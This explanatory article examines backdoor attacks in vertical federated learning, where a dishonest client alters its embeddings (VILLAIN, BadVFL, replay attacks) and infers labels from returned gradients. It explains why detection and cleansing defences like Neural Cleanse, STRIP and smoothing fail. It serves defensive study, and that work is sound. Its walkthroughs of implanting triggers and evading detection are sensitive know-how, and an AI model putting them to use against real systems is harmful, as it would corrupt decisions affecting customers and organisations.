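# Why defences against input-trigger backdoors can fail when the attacker alters embeddings

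## How parties learn from shared embeddings, and where one of them can tamper

Vertical federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several organisations hold about the same people or items, without any of them sharing its records. Each organisation runs its own part of the model on its own data and sends only the output, a vector of numbers called an embedding, to a central party. The central party holds the labels, which are the correct answers the model should learn to predict. Because it does not see the raw data, it cannot directly check that an embedding came from the record it represents. A dishonest participant can therefore steer the model's predictions by sending altered embeddings.

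Such attacks are a type of backdoor, which researchers first studied in models that take raw inputs such as photographs. The established defences, developed for those models, search for the pattern that triggers the backdoor, remove the neurons that respond to it, or clean the training data. How well they work against altered embeddings depends on where the tampering happens and what the central party can observe.

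*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the arrangement with an insurance company that wants to predict the risk of taking on a new customer. The insurer has labels for existing customers. A maker of wearable devices has records of how active those customers are, and a clinic has records of their health, but privacy law prevents both from sharing them. *Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), describes a real case in which the Chinese bank WeBank works with an invoice agency to build financial risk models for its business customers.

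In this example, the insurer is the server and the other two firms are clients. Many papers call the server the "active party" and the clients "passive parties". The server may also contribute its own data, though here the insurer contributes only labels. When the parts of the model are neural networks, the method is also called vertical split learning.

In horizontal federated learning, the better-known form, each client holds the same kinds of data about different people. Each client trains a complete copy of the model and sends its parameters or gradients to a server that merges them. Each client then uses the finished model on its own, whereas in vertical federated learning the clients must supply embeddings for every prediction.

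### One training step

Before training starts, the parties agree on a design and work out which customers they have in common. They do this with private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals the shared customer numbers without exposing the rest of anyone's list. The server then picks a batch of customers, and the parties repeat the following steps until the model stops improving. For a single customer and $N$ clients:

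1. Client $i$ takes its raw data $x_i$ and runs them through its own network, the bottom model $f_i$, which has parameters $\theta_i$. The output is the embedding $e_i = f_i(x_i; \theta_i)$, which the client sends to the server.
2. The server joins the embeddings end to end and feeds them to its own network, the top model $g$, with parameters $\varphi$. The output is a prediction $\hat{y} = g(e_1, \dots, e_N; \varphi)$.
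3. The server compares the prediction with the true label $y$ by computing a loss $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$, a number that grows with the error. It adjusts the top model to reduce the loss: $\varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \eta\, \partial \ell / \partial \varphi$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. The server returns to each client the gradient $\partial \ell / \partial e_i$. This vector gives the rate at which the loss would change if the numbers in that client's embedding changed slightly.
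5. Client $i$ uses the chain rule, $\partial \ell / \partial \theta_i = (\partial \ell / \partial e_i)(\partial e_i / \partial \theta_i)$, to find out how its own parameters affected the loss, and updates its bottom model accordingly.

The embeddings are fairly large. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each client sends 512 numbers per image or 100 per row of tabular data.

After training, the model remains split among the parties. When someone new applies for insurance, the server sends the applicant's number to the clients, the clients compute their embeddings, and the top model makes its prediction from all of them. In the standard design, every client must take part. Valdeira, Wang and Chi (2024), in *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference*, point out that this makes only 12.5 per cent of the records usable if each of three clients has data on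 a given person with probability one half, and that the whole model stops working if a client leaves.

The same dependence makes a dishonest client hard to remove. Zhao and colleagues argue that expelling a suspect is impractical because the parties would usually have to rebuild the system from scratch. Valdeira and colleagues, however, average whatever embeddings are available instead of joining them end to end, and train the model to work with any subset of clients. With such a model, the server could presumably drop a suspect and continue with less information.

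### What the server can see and change

The server is responsible for defence in this setting. It can store and alter every embedding before the top model uses it, and it can alter the gradients before sending them back.

| Item | Can the server see it? | Can the server change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from all clients | Yes, unless encryption hides them | Yes, before they enter the top model |
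| Labels | Yes | Yes |
| Top model | Yes | Yes |
| Gradients for the embeddings | Yes | Yes, before returning them |
| Clients' raw data | No | No |
| Clients' bottom models | No | Only indirectly, through the gradients |

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes versions of this setup in which clients encrypt their embeddings and a third party handles decryption, to stop the server from reconstructing the raw data. A defence that inspects individual embeddings needs them unencrypted, so using it gives up some of that privacy.

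A client has access only to its own data, its own bottom model, the embeddings it sends and the gradients it gets back. It does not see the labels, the top model or what the other clients send.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor is a learned link between a hidden signal, called the trigger, and an output the attacker chose, called the target class. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. In the insurance example, the wearables firm might choose "low risk" as the target class and sell approvals to people the insurer would otherwise turn down.

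The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first backdoor attack of this type to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to the target class. A client in vertical federated learning cannot change labels, because the server holds them, so it can only use clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters training samples whose labels stay correct.

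This restriction makes the attack harder. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the patch attack using only images that already belonged to the target class. Even with 25 per cent poisoning, the attack worked more than half the time for only one class. A model can easily classify a picture labelled "bird" from the bird itself, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the poisoned images slightly, which made the ordinary features harder to use and left the patch as the easiest clue.

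The client has a second problem: it needs to know which training samples belong to the target class. Label inference is a client's attempt to work out labels that it is not shown, and the returned gradients give it something to go on. Suppose the top model is a single linear layer followed by a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $k$, and $W_k$ the weights that connect the client's embedding to that class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the client receives

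$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_i} = \sum_k p_k W_k - W_y .$$

The true label $y$ enters through the last term. Two customers with the same label share that term, so their gradients tend to point in similar directions, and a client that knows one customer's label can guess the other's. As the model improves, $p_y$ approaches 1 and the two terms cancel, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that gradients reveal labels only early in training.

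The client still needs a known example to start from, and researchers disagree about whether it would have one. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, consider a few labelled examples realistic, since partners typically exchange some before they train together. Zhao and colleagues reply that the server need not even tell its clients what the classes mean, and conclude that no existing attack is feasible for a client with no knowledge of the task. The answer probably varies by contract. A clinic that works with an insurer can make a good guess at what the insurer is predicting, but that does not give it any particular customer's label.

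Two numbers describe how well an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of manipulated samples that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues count only samples that did not belong there already:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr(\hat{y}' = t \mid y \neq t),$$

where $t$ is the target class and $\hat{y}'$ is the prediction after the manipulation. Clean accuracy is accuracy on samples that nobody has manipulated, and an attacker wants it to stay high so that the server suspects nothing. For defences a third number matters, recovered accuracy: the share of manipulated samples that get their correct label once the defence is in place. A defence can stop the model from saying "low risk" and still leave it with a wrong answer.

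Papers compute these figures differently. Zhao and colleagues calculate the success rate for each true class and then average the rates, so that one common class cannot dominate the result. They also include the target class, so a trigger with no effect on a perfect two-class model would score 50 per cent. Under Turner and colleagues' definition it would score zero. For clean and recovered accuracy, Zhao and colleagues use macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses within each class and gives every class equal weight. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those in the papers that introduced the attacks.

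### Three places to tamper

A dishonest client can tamper with its raw data, with its embeddings during both training and use, or with its embeddings only once the model is in use. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between backdoors in a client's local data, poisoned embeddings and adversarial changes to embeddings.

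In **raw-data tampering**, the client adds a trigger $\delta$ to some of its own records during training and again at inference, and its bottom model turns each altered record into an embedding, $f_i(x_i + \delta)$. This is closest to the classic backdoor. The trigger must still have an effect after the bottom model processes the record, and it must keep within the limits of the data, such as the valid range of a pixel.

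Two attacks of this type from 2023 are both called BadVFL. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them. The attacker starts from one record known to belong to the target class and finds others by comparing gradients. The attacker then replaces the features of those records with those of randomly chosen records and adds the trigger, so that the trigger is the only thing they have in common. With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was above 93 per cent on three image datasets and one dataset of film reviews.

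In *BadVFL*, Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023) instead train a stand-in for the top model on a small labelled dataset and use it to guess the labels. They then alter target-class images until their embeddings resemble those of triggered images from another class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate reached 85 per cent with 10 per cent of the target class poisoned, while clean accuracy fell from 81 to 77 per cent.

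In their CIFAR-10 tests, both teams simulated the two parties by splitting each photograph down the middle. Two halves of a photograph have much more in common than a clinic's records and step-counter data, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work in an insurance case.

In **embedding poisoning**, the client computes its embeddings honestly from unaltered records, but changes some of them before sending them, for example to $f_i(x_i) + \delta$. It does this during training to implant the backdoor, and again at inference to activate it. VILLAIN, a 2023 attack, works this way. The trigger is added after the bottom model runs, so the client doesn't have to keep pixel values valid or account for how that model would change the trigger.

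In **inference-only tampering**, the client follows the rules throughout training. Once the model is in use, the client replaces its embedding for a chosen person with one that pushes the top model towards the target class. Liu and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2026. An earlier example is the "replay attack" in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The client stores embeddings of samples that the model confidently places in the target class, and later sends one of them in place of another person's embedding.

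An inference-only attacker's influence is limited by how much the top model learned to rely on its unaltered embeddings during training. If the top model relies mostly on the clinic, the wearables firm may not be able to change the outcome whatever it sends. Qiu and colleagues addressed this by adding a poisoning phase, which turns the attack into embedding poisoning. During training, the client adds random noise to the embeddings of samples it knows to be in the target class, and the top model learns to associate the noise with that class. With the poisoning phase, a client holding only 10 per cent of the features reached an attack success rate close to 90 per cent on a two-class task.

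For a defender, the most important distinction is between embedding poisoning and inference-only tampering. In embedding poisoning, the attacker leaves the raw data untouched but adds a trigger to the embeddings that the server uses to train the top model. An audit of the client's records would find nothing wrong, even though the top model's weights have adapted to the trigger. In inference-only tampering, training is clean, so the defender has no poisoned samples to filter out and no implanted link to remove from the top model. The only evidence is the embedding that arrives with the fraudulent request.

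Papers on vertical federated learning call both kinds of attack backdoors, which obscures this difference. NIST defines a backdoor attack as a form of poisoning, so tampering only at inference does not qualify. The closest category in its taxonomy is the evasion attack, in which the attacker changes an input so that a model misclassifies it.

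## A trigger added to embeddings: the VILLAIN attack

VILLAIN is an embedding-poisoning attack from researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how one client can use it to plant a backdoor in the server's top model without seeing the labels or altering any of its own records. They call it the first attempt at a backdoor in vertical split learning, although Qiu and colleagues had published their replay attack, which included a poisoning phase, a year earlier.

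VILLAIN has become the usual test case for defences. Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) used it in *VFLIP* to test what they describe as the first backdoor defence designed for vertical federated learning. Two papers on newer defences, *SecureSplit* (2026) and *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), cite it as the main example of tampering with embeddings. Bai and colleagues report that the attack withstood several established defences, including pruning and trigger search.

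### What the attacker knows

The attack assumes one dishonest client that has the usual limited view but also knows that one particular sample belongs to the target class. The client knows which customers are in each training batch but does not choose them. Once the model is in use, the server may share its predictions, which would let the client check whether the attack worked.

### How a trigger changes one decision

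Suppose that the insurer's top model is a simple weighted sum. Client A is the wearables firm and client B is the clinic, and each sends an embedding of two numbers. The insurer approves an applicant if the score

$$m = w_A \cdot e_A + w_B \cdot e_B$$

is positive. Training has produced the weights $w_A = (2, -1)$ and $w_B = (1, 1)$. For one applicant, the honest embeddings are $e_A = (-1, 0.5)$ and $e_B = (0.5, -0.5)$, so

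$$m = (-2 - 0.5) + (0.5 - 0.5) = -2.5,$$

and the insurer turns the applicant down. Now the wearables firm adds the trigger $t = (1, -1)$ to its embedding and sends $(0, -0.5)$ instead. The new score is

$$m' = (0 + 0.5) + (0.5 - 0.5) = 0.5,$$

and the insurer approves the application. The applicant's activity records are the same as before, and so is everything the clinic sent.

The trigger raises every applicant's score by $w_A \cdot t = 3$. That is enough here because the clinic's embedding contributes nothing to the score. If the clinic's contribution were $-1$, the score would rise from $-3.5$ to $-0.5$ and the insurer would still reject the applicant. The attacking client therefore wants $w_A \cdot t$ to be large enough to outweigh the other clients' contributions, and VILLAIN uses the training process to make it that large.

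### Why the top model learns the trigger

During training, the client adds the trigger to some of its embeddings for customers in the target class. The same simple model makes it possible to follow the effect. Let $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$ be the predicted probability of approval, and let the label $y$ be 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". When the server trains on an approved customer whose embedding carries the trigger, it updates its weights for client A as follows:

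$$w_A \leftarrow w_A + \eta\,(1 - p)(e_A + t).$$

The trigger's effect on the score, $w_A \cdot t$, then changes by

$$\eta\,(1 - p)\left(e_A \cdot t + \lVert t \rVert^2\right).$$

The first term in the last bracket depends on the customer and can have either sign. The second term is always positive and is the same for every poisoned sample, so repeated poisoning tends to push the trigger's effect upwards. Eventually the top model treats the pattern as evidence for approval, regardless of the customer's actual features. Real top models have several layers, but they too learn the association because the pattern appears with only one label.

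If the client adds the trigger to the embedding of a customer whose label is "reject", the update has the opposite sign and the term $\lVert t \rVert^2$ reduces the trigger's effect. Poisoning customers at random would produce updates that largely cancel out, so the client has to infer the labels first.

The factor $(1 - p)$ reflects the difficulty Turner and colleagues had with patches on photographs. When the ordinary features are enough, $p$ is close to 1 and the model learns little from the trigger. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, likewise found that models tend to ignore triggers because they learn the original features instead.

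### How the gradients give the labels away

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, showed how much a client can learn about labels in a two-class task without breaking any rules. With only two classes, the gradient formula given earlier reduces to the prediction error, $p - y$, times a factor that does not depend on the label, here $w_A$. For the applicant with a score of $-2.5$, $p$ is about 0.08. If the label is "reject", the wearables firm gets back

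$$0.08 \times (2, -1) = (0.16, -0.08),$$

and if it is "approve",

$$-0.92 \times (2, -1) = (-1.84, 0.92).$$

The two gradients point in opposite directions. On Criteo, an advertising dataset, Li and colleagues compared each gradient's direction with that of one known positive example. This separated the two classes perfectly at the several points they checked in the first 500 training steps. They add that a client may not need the known example if it knows which class is rarer, because the larger group of similar gradients must belong to the common class. A wearables firm that knew what the insurer was predicting could reasonably guess that most applicants are good risks.

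Gradients become less informative as the model improves, so Bai and colleagues deliberately cause an error with a technique they call embedding swapping. The client first sends a customer's real embedding and records the size of the gradient. The next time that customer appears, the client instead sends the embedding of its known target-class sample and compares the two gradients.

Suppose the known sample is an approved customer with the embedding $(1, -0.5)$, which contributes 2.5 to the score. If the wearables firm sends this embedding for the applicant above and the applicant's label is "reject", the score becomes 2.5, the model is badly wrong, and the gradient is about twelve times as long as before. If a customer's label is "approve", the swapped embedding fits the label and the gradient stays small. The firm therefore concludes that customers whose gradients stay small probably belong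 to the target class.

The server could look for different customers with identical embeddings, but the attack draws on several target-class embeddings to make the repetition less obvious. The server could also add noise to the gradients to hinder label inference. In Bai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, noise that cut the accuracy of label inference to 21 per cent also cut the model's accuracy on clean inputs to 26 per cent.

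The attack depends heavily on these guesses. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues combined the same type of trigger with four methods of label inference. Two came from earlier work by Fu and colleagues. Another, ExPLoit, tries to reconstruct the server's model. It did badly here, possibly because it was designed for a client that holds all the features.

| Label inference method | Samples guessed to be in the target class that really were | Attack success rate |
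|---|---|---|
| ExPLoit | 19% | 17% |
| Fu and colleagues, passive | 68% | 79% |
| Fu and colleagues, active | 76% | 85% |
| Embedding swapping (VILLAIN) | 96% | 99% |

It is less clear how well label inference would work on real business data. To save effort, VILLAIN runs the swapping test only on samples that a classifier, using the client's own embeddings, picks as most likely to be in the target class. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, found that inferring labels from embeddings works mainly when the classes already look different in the client's data. When they reassigned the labels to break this link, accuracy fell sharply. Half a photograph of a ship looks quite different from half a photograph of a dog, but step counts are probably a much weaker guide to an insurer's labels. The finding does not apply directly to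 the swapping test, which uses gradients, but a poor classifier would give the test fewer useful samples.

### Results without a defence

Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN on four image datasets and two tables of bank customer data. In most experiments, two clients each held half of the features, and the attacker poisoned 1 per cent of the embeddings it sent. The average attack success rate was above 90 per cent. The backdoor became effective within two to nine passes through the training data.

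The poisoned samples are only 1 per cent of the data, but they all come from the target class. Each of CIFAR-10's ten classes makes up a tenth of the data, so the attacker poisoned about 10 per cent of the target class, the same share as in Naseri and colleagues' attack on raw images.

Bai and colleagues report that the attack lowers clean accuracy by less than 1 per cent. In one of their comparisons, however, accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, it rose from 66.9 to 70.5 per cent. A server would find differences of this size hard to notice because it has no attack-free run of the same model to compare with.

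The attacker did not need to know how the server had built its model. The success rate stayed above 90 per cent with top models of three to seven layers. It also remained fairly high when the server added or averaged the embeddings instead of joining them end to end, although it fell to 71 per cent in one case. The form of the trigger mattered more. When the client overwrote part of its embedding with a fixed pattern instead of adding a pattern to it, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 24 per cent. The added pattern also varied slightly during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding rather than overwriting.

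The attack was much less effective with more clients. The table gives attack success rates with two clients and with the largest number tested, along with results for a trigger in the raw data.

| Dataset | Embedding trigger, 2 clients | Embedding trigger, most clients tested | Raw-data trigger, 2 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 87% (16 clients) | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 24% (16 clients) | 100% |
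| CINIC-10 (small photographs) | 100% | 37% (16 clients) | 99% |
| ImageNette | 93% | 37% (16 clients) | 42–99%, depending on trigger size |
| Bank Marketing | 98% | 77% (6 clients) | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 100% | 66% (6 clients) | 100% |

With 16 clients, the attacker supplies only a sixteenth of the top model's input, so the other clients can more easily outweigh the trigger. Bai and colleagues give this explanation, but their figures suggest a second cause. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of label inference fell from 96 to 65 per cent, so about a third of the samples the client took for target-class samples were from other classes. A sixteenth of a small photograph also contains very little information, and clean accuracy without an attack fell from 78 to 66 per cent. On a simulated table with 1,024 columns, where each of 16 clients still had 64 features, the attack success rate was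 69 per cent. The number of clients alone is therefore a poor guide to a system's safety.

These figures come from the attack's designers, who chose the models and settings. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested nine attacks in a common setting. VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 10 per cent, about the rate expected from a trigger with no effect, given how they defined success.

Other researchers have since developed attacks that work directly on embeddings. *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that replaces the client's entire embedding with a trigger vector for a small number of target-class samples, and reports success rates of up to 94 per cent on four datasets. *Targeted Poisoning Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning via Embedding Manipulation* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces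 two more attacks, LMP and PMP, which use triggers tailored to the target class.

### The same attack with a trigger in the raw data

Bai and colleagues found that VILLAIN also works when the attacker, instead of altering the embeddings directly, puts the trigger in the client's raw data and lets the bottom model turn the altered records into embeddings. With a small trigger, the success rate exceeded 98 per cent on five of the six datasets. ImageNette needed a larger trigger for the rate to reach 99 per cent.

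The client's choice affects which checks can find the attack. If the trigger is in the raw data, an auditor who inspected the wearables firm's records could find the same odd pattern in many of them. With an embedding trigger, the records are genuine, so the auditor would have to rerun the firm's bottom model on them and compare the results with the embeddings the insurer received. The insurer cannot do this alone, nor can it use a defence that needs to examine or alter the raw input, unless it treats the embeddings as the input.

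## Searching for the trigger and disturbing the input

An insurer that treats the embeddings as its input can try two backdoor defences from 2019, both designed for image classifiers. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from a trained model. STRIP heavily disturbs each new input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Both rely on the trigger working on almost any input, but also on properties of photographs that embeddings lack.

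### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean model, it takes a large change to get pictures of every other class labelled "bird". If the model has a backdoor for "bird", adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works on all pictures can be no larger than the trigger. The defender does not know the target class, so they look for the smallest such change for each class.

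The change consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the new colours, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask determines how far the pattern covers the original image $x$:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For a candidate class $t$, the defender takes a set $X$ of clean images and uses gradient descent to solve

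$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f(x'),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered images to class $t$. The second is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that $f$ assigns more than 99 per cent of the altered images to $t$.

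The defender now has one mask size $s_k$ for each class $k$ and computes an anomaly index:

$$\text{index}_k = \frac{|s_k - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - \operatorname{median}(s)|}.$$

The denominator measures the usual spread of the mask sizes, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. The defender flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 16, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 pixels. The median is 69 and the median distance from it is 6.5, so the class with the 16-pixel mask has an index of about 5.5. The next smallest mask has an index of 0.9.

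In the main tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. On handwritten digits, the attacker's trigger was a 16-pixel square in one corner, and the search found a mask of size 12 in the same corner. Wang, Yao and colleagues then used the recovered triggers to retrain the models, which cut the attack success rate to below 7 per cent in every case.

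The method works less well on large triggers. On traffic signs, once the trigger covered more than about 19 per cent of the picture, its mask was no longer unusually small. In the ten-class example, enlarging the mask from 16 to 55 pixels would lower its index to 1.5.

The outlier rule also needs several classes to compare. With only two, both masks are equally far from the median, and each has an index of $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, whatever the model has learned. The rule could therefore never flag an insurer's model that only approves or rejects applicants.

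### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, look for the trigger's effect on individual predictions. A trigger that works on any picture should keep working when another picture partly covers it. For each incoming picture, the defender takes the following steps:

1. Make $N$ copies and blend each with a different clean picture.
2. Run the model on each blend to get the probability $p_{n,k}$ that blend $n$ belongs to class $k$.
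3. Compute the average entropy of these predictions, $H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_n \sum_k p_{n,k} \log_2 p_{n,k}$.
4. Flag the picture if $H$ is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1, and a split of 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.08. When the defender blends a handwritten 8 with a 3, the model's prediction usually becomes uncertain. If the 8 carries a trigger, the model still predicts the target class with high confidence. To set the threshold, the defender measures the entropy $H$ on clean pictures and picks a value that only a small share of them, such as 1 per cent, fall below.

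On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues blended each picture with 100 others. The lowest entropy among 2,000 clean pictures was 0.029, while the highest among 2,000 pictures with a small trigger was below 0.00000001. STRIP also detected a faint cartoon cat that covered the whole picture, a large trigger of the kind Neural Cleanse tends to miss. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes.

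### What changes at the embeddings

Both defences assume that the defender can run the whole model, from raw input to prediction, and has some inputs known to be clean. The insurer has only the top model and the embeddings from training, and cannot tell which embeddings a client has altered. Neural Cleanse also assumes that it is clear what makes a trigger "small". Wang, Yao and colleagues note that extending their method beyond images will require a new description of how triggers work and a new measure of how vulnerable a class is.

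Suppose that the insurer runs the search on the wearables firm's embedding $e$ instead of a picture. A pixel cannot be brighter than white, which limits what a small mask can do. As Cho and colleagues point out, embeddings in vertical federated learning have no such limit. The search could set every mask value to a tiny number $\varepsilon$ and the pattern to $v/\varepsilon$, which gives

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,e + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{v}{\varepsilon} \approx e + v .$$

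This adds any shift $v$ to the embedding using a mask whose size goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. Every class would end up with a mask of almost zero size, so no class would stand out as an outlier.

The insurer could penalise the length of the shift instead, but that length depends on how the embeddings are scaled. If the wearables firm multiplied one number in its embeddings by ten, the top model could compensate with a weight a tenth as large. Its predictions would stay the same, but a shift in that number would have to be ten times as long to have the same effect. A dishonest client could scale up the numbers that carry its trigger so that the shift needed to activate the backdoor no longer looked short.

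Dividing each number by its standard deviation would undo the stretching. On that scale, VILLAIN's trigger is small. By default it moves each number it touches by 0.4 standard deviations, while two customers' embeddings typically differ by about 1.4. A search might therefore find the trigger, unless ordinary differences between customers include shifts that are just as short.

The earlier example shows how that can happen. The rejected applicant's embedding was $(-1, 0.5)$ and an approved customer's was $(1, -0.5)$. With the weights $(2, -1)$, the decision changes if we add a vector to the applicant's embedding that points in the same direction as $(1, -0.5)$ and is slightly longer. This vector is only slightly more than half the difference between the two customers' genuine embeddings, and it can be shorter than the trigger $(1, -1)$. A model with these weights and no backdoor would give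 the same search result, so the insurer would have discovered only that activity records count towards approval.

Bai and colleagues ran a detector of this general type on the top model, calculating the change needed to move clean samples into the target class. They report that VILLAIN always stayed below the detector's threshold, but they neither name the detector nor give its scores, so readers cannot tell why the search failed or how close it came to succeeding. If they used Neural Cleanse's outlier rule, it could not have flagged VILLAIN on the two bank datasets, because both have only two classes.

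STRIP is easier to adapt. The insurer can keep the wearables firm's embedding fixed, replace the clinic's embedding with those of other customers, and see whether the prediction stays the same. This requires only the top model and stored embeddings. The difficulty is that an honest embedding can also produce stable predictions. Suppose that the clinic's contribution to the score varies between $-1$ and $1$:

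| Wearables firm's embedding | Contribution to the score | Range of total scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, approved customer: $(1, -0.5)$ | 2.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | Always "approve" |
| Rejected applicant with trigger: $(0, -0.5)$ | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Varies |

STRIP would rate the honest customer as more suspicious than the fraudulent application. A stronger trigger would make the fraudulent prediction stable too, but the insurer still could not tell the two apart. The insurer could instead blend the firm's embedding of one customer with its embeddings of others, as STRIP does with pictures. But an equal blend would halve the trigger and cut its effect on the score from 3 to 1.5. Bai and colleagues did not test STRIP, so it is not known how often these problems would arise with a real top model.

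### Noise, swapping and smoothing

The insurer could also skip detection and alter every embedding in the hope of breaking the trigger. Some image defences do this by transforming each picture before it reaches the model. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring can move a trigger patch to the opposite corner, where it may no longer work. Embeddings have no similar harmless transformation, because the top model relies on each number being in a fixed position.

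Bai and colleagues tried three alterations, and Cho and colleagues repeated the test with noise. The table shows results for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10. The starting values for swapping come from Bai and colleagues' main experiment.

| Alteration | Tested by | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Cho and colleagues | 87.0% → 83.0% | 76.8% → 73.2% |
| Swapping the two halves of the attacker's embedding | Bai and colleagues | 98.7% → 87.4% | 76.9% → 51.3% |
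| Smoothing neighbouring numbers | Bai and colleagues | 98.4% → 95.9% | 76.1% → 68.2% |

Bai and colleagues tested five levels of noise and found that clean accuracy fell faster than the attack success rate. Cho and colleagues used four clients, one of them an attacker without access to the labels, and increased the noise until clean accuracy began to fall. Across their five datasets, noise never reduced the success rate of a single attacker using VILLAIN by much more than five percentage points.

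Noise disturbs the honest information as well as the trigger. The trigger has an advantage because it is a consistent pattern across many numbers, and random errors in those numbers partly cancel out. During training, the attacker also randomly leaves out parts of the trigger and varies its strength between 0.6 and 1.2 times the normal value, so the top model learns to respond to damaged versions of it.

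The results for swapping and smoothing follow from the trigger's pattern. VILLAIN adds a fixed amount to two consecutive numbers in the embedding, subtracts it from the next two, and repeats.

In the **swapping** test, the server exchanged the left and right halves of the attacker's embedding. When the trigger covers all 64 numbers, each half contains eight complete repeats, so the pattern looks the same after the swap. The honest numbers end up in the wrong places, which explains the large loss of clean accuracy. Bank Marketing was an exception, where the attack success rate fell to 64 per cent and clean accuracy was 93 per cent. The test also favoured the defender, because a real server would not know whose embedding to swap.

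**Smoothing** replaces each number with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours. At the strongest setting, the weights, or kernel, are $[0.4, 0.2, 0.4]$. For the first $+1$ in the pattern, the neighbours are $-1$ and $+1$, so the result is

$$0.4 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times (+1) + 0.4 \times (+1) = 0.2 .$$

Every number inside the pattern has one positive and one negative neighbour, which cancel and leave only the middle term. The output is $+0.2, +0.2, -0.2, -0.2$, the same pattern at one fifth of the size. If the server smooths embeddings throughout training, the top model can compensate by learning larger weights for the pattern. If the server smooths them only after training, the success rate of 95.9 per cent means that the trigger usually still works at one fifth of its size.

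Smoothing an embedding damages the legitimate information more than it weakens the attack. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but averaging neighbouring numbers in an embedding can mix unrelated information. On handwritten digits, the strongest smoothing cut clean accuracy from 96 to 38 per cent, while the attack still succeeded 92 per cent of the time.

A different kernel, $[0.5, 0, 0.5]$, would erase this particular trigger almost completely, because it replaces each number with the average of its two neighbours, and the trigger's contributions to those neighbours cancel. The attacker could respond with another pattern. For example, a trigger that adds the same amount to every number would pass through any such averaging almost unchanged. If the server could first find the exact pattern, it would not need smoothing. It could remove only the part of each embedding that lies along the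 pattern and leave the other 63 directions alone, probably with little loss of clean accuracy.

### Searching inside the model

Since 2022, researchers have developed trigger searches that work on a model's internal layers, or "feature space". An embedding is the output of one such layer, so these methods seem suited to detecting attacks that alter embeddings. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) present FeatureRE as the first such method for detecting backdoors. They recognise that scale is a problem, because internal values have no natural limits and rescaling a network's weights can change those values without changing its output.

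FeatureRE splits the model in two, much as vertical federated learning does. The first part, $A$, turns a picture into internal features, and the second part, $B$, turns the features into a prediction. The defender then searches for two things together:

- a small change to the raw picture, which an auxiliary neural network produces;
- a small set of internal features that take nearly the same values whenever the picture contains that change, and that make $B$ predict the target class.

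The link to a small change in the picture limits the search, which feature space alone does not do. With ten clean pictures per class, FeatureRE correctly classified an average of 93 per cent of models as clean or infected. Its detection accuracy fell from 98 to 65 per cent when the attacker controlled training and mixed the trigger's features with ordinary ones, although this also reduced the model's accuracy on clean pictures from 94 to 87 per cent. *BAN* (2024) also finds that FeatureRE and two later methods generalise poorly to backdoors with ordinary input triggers.

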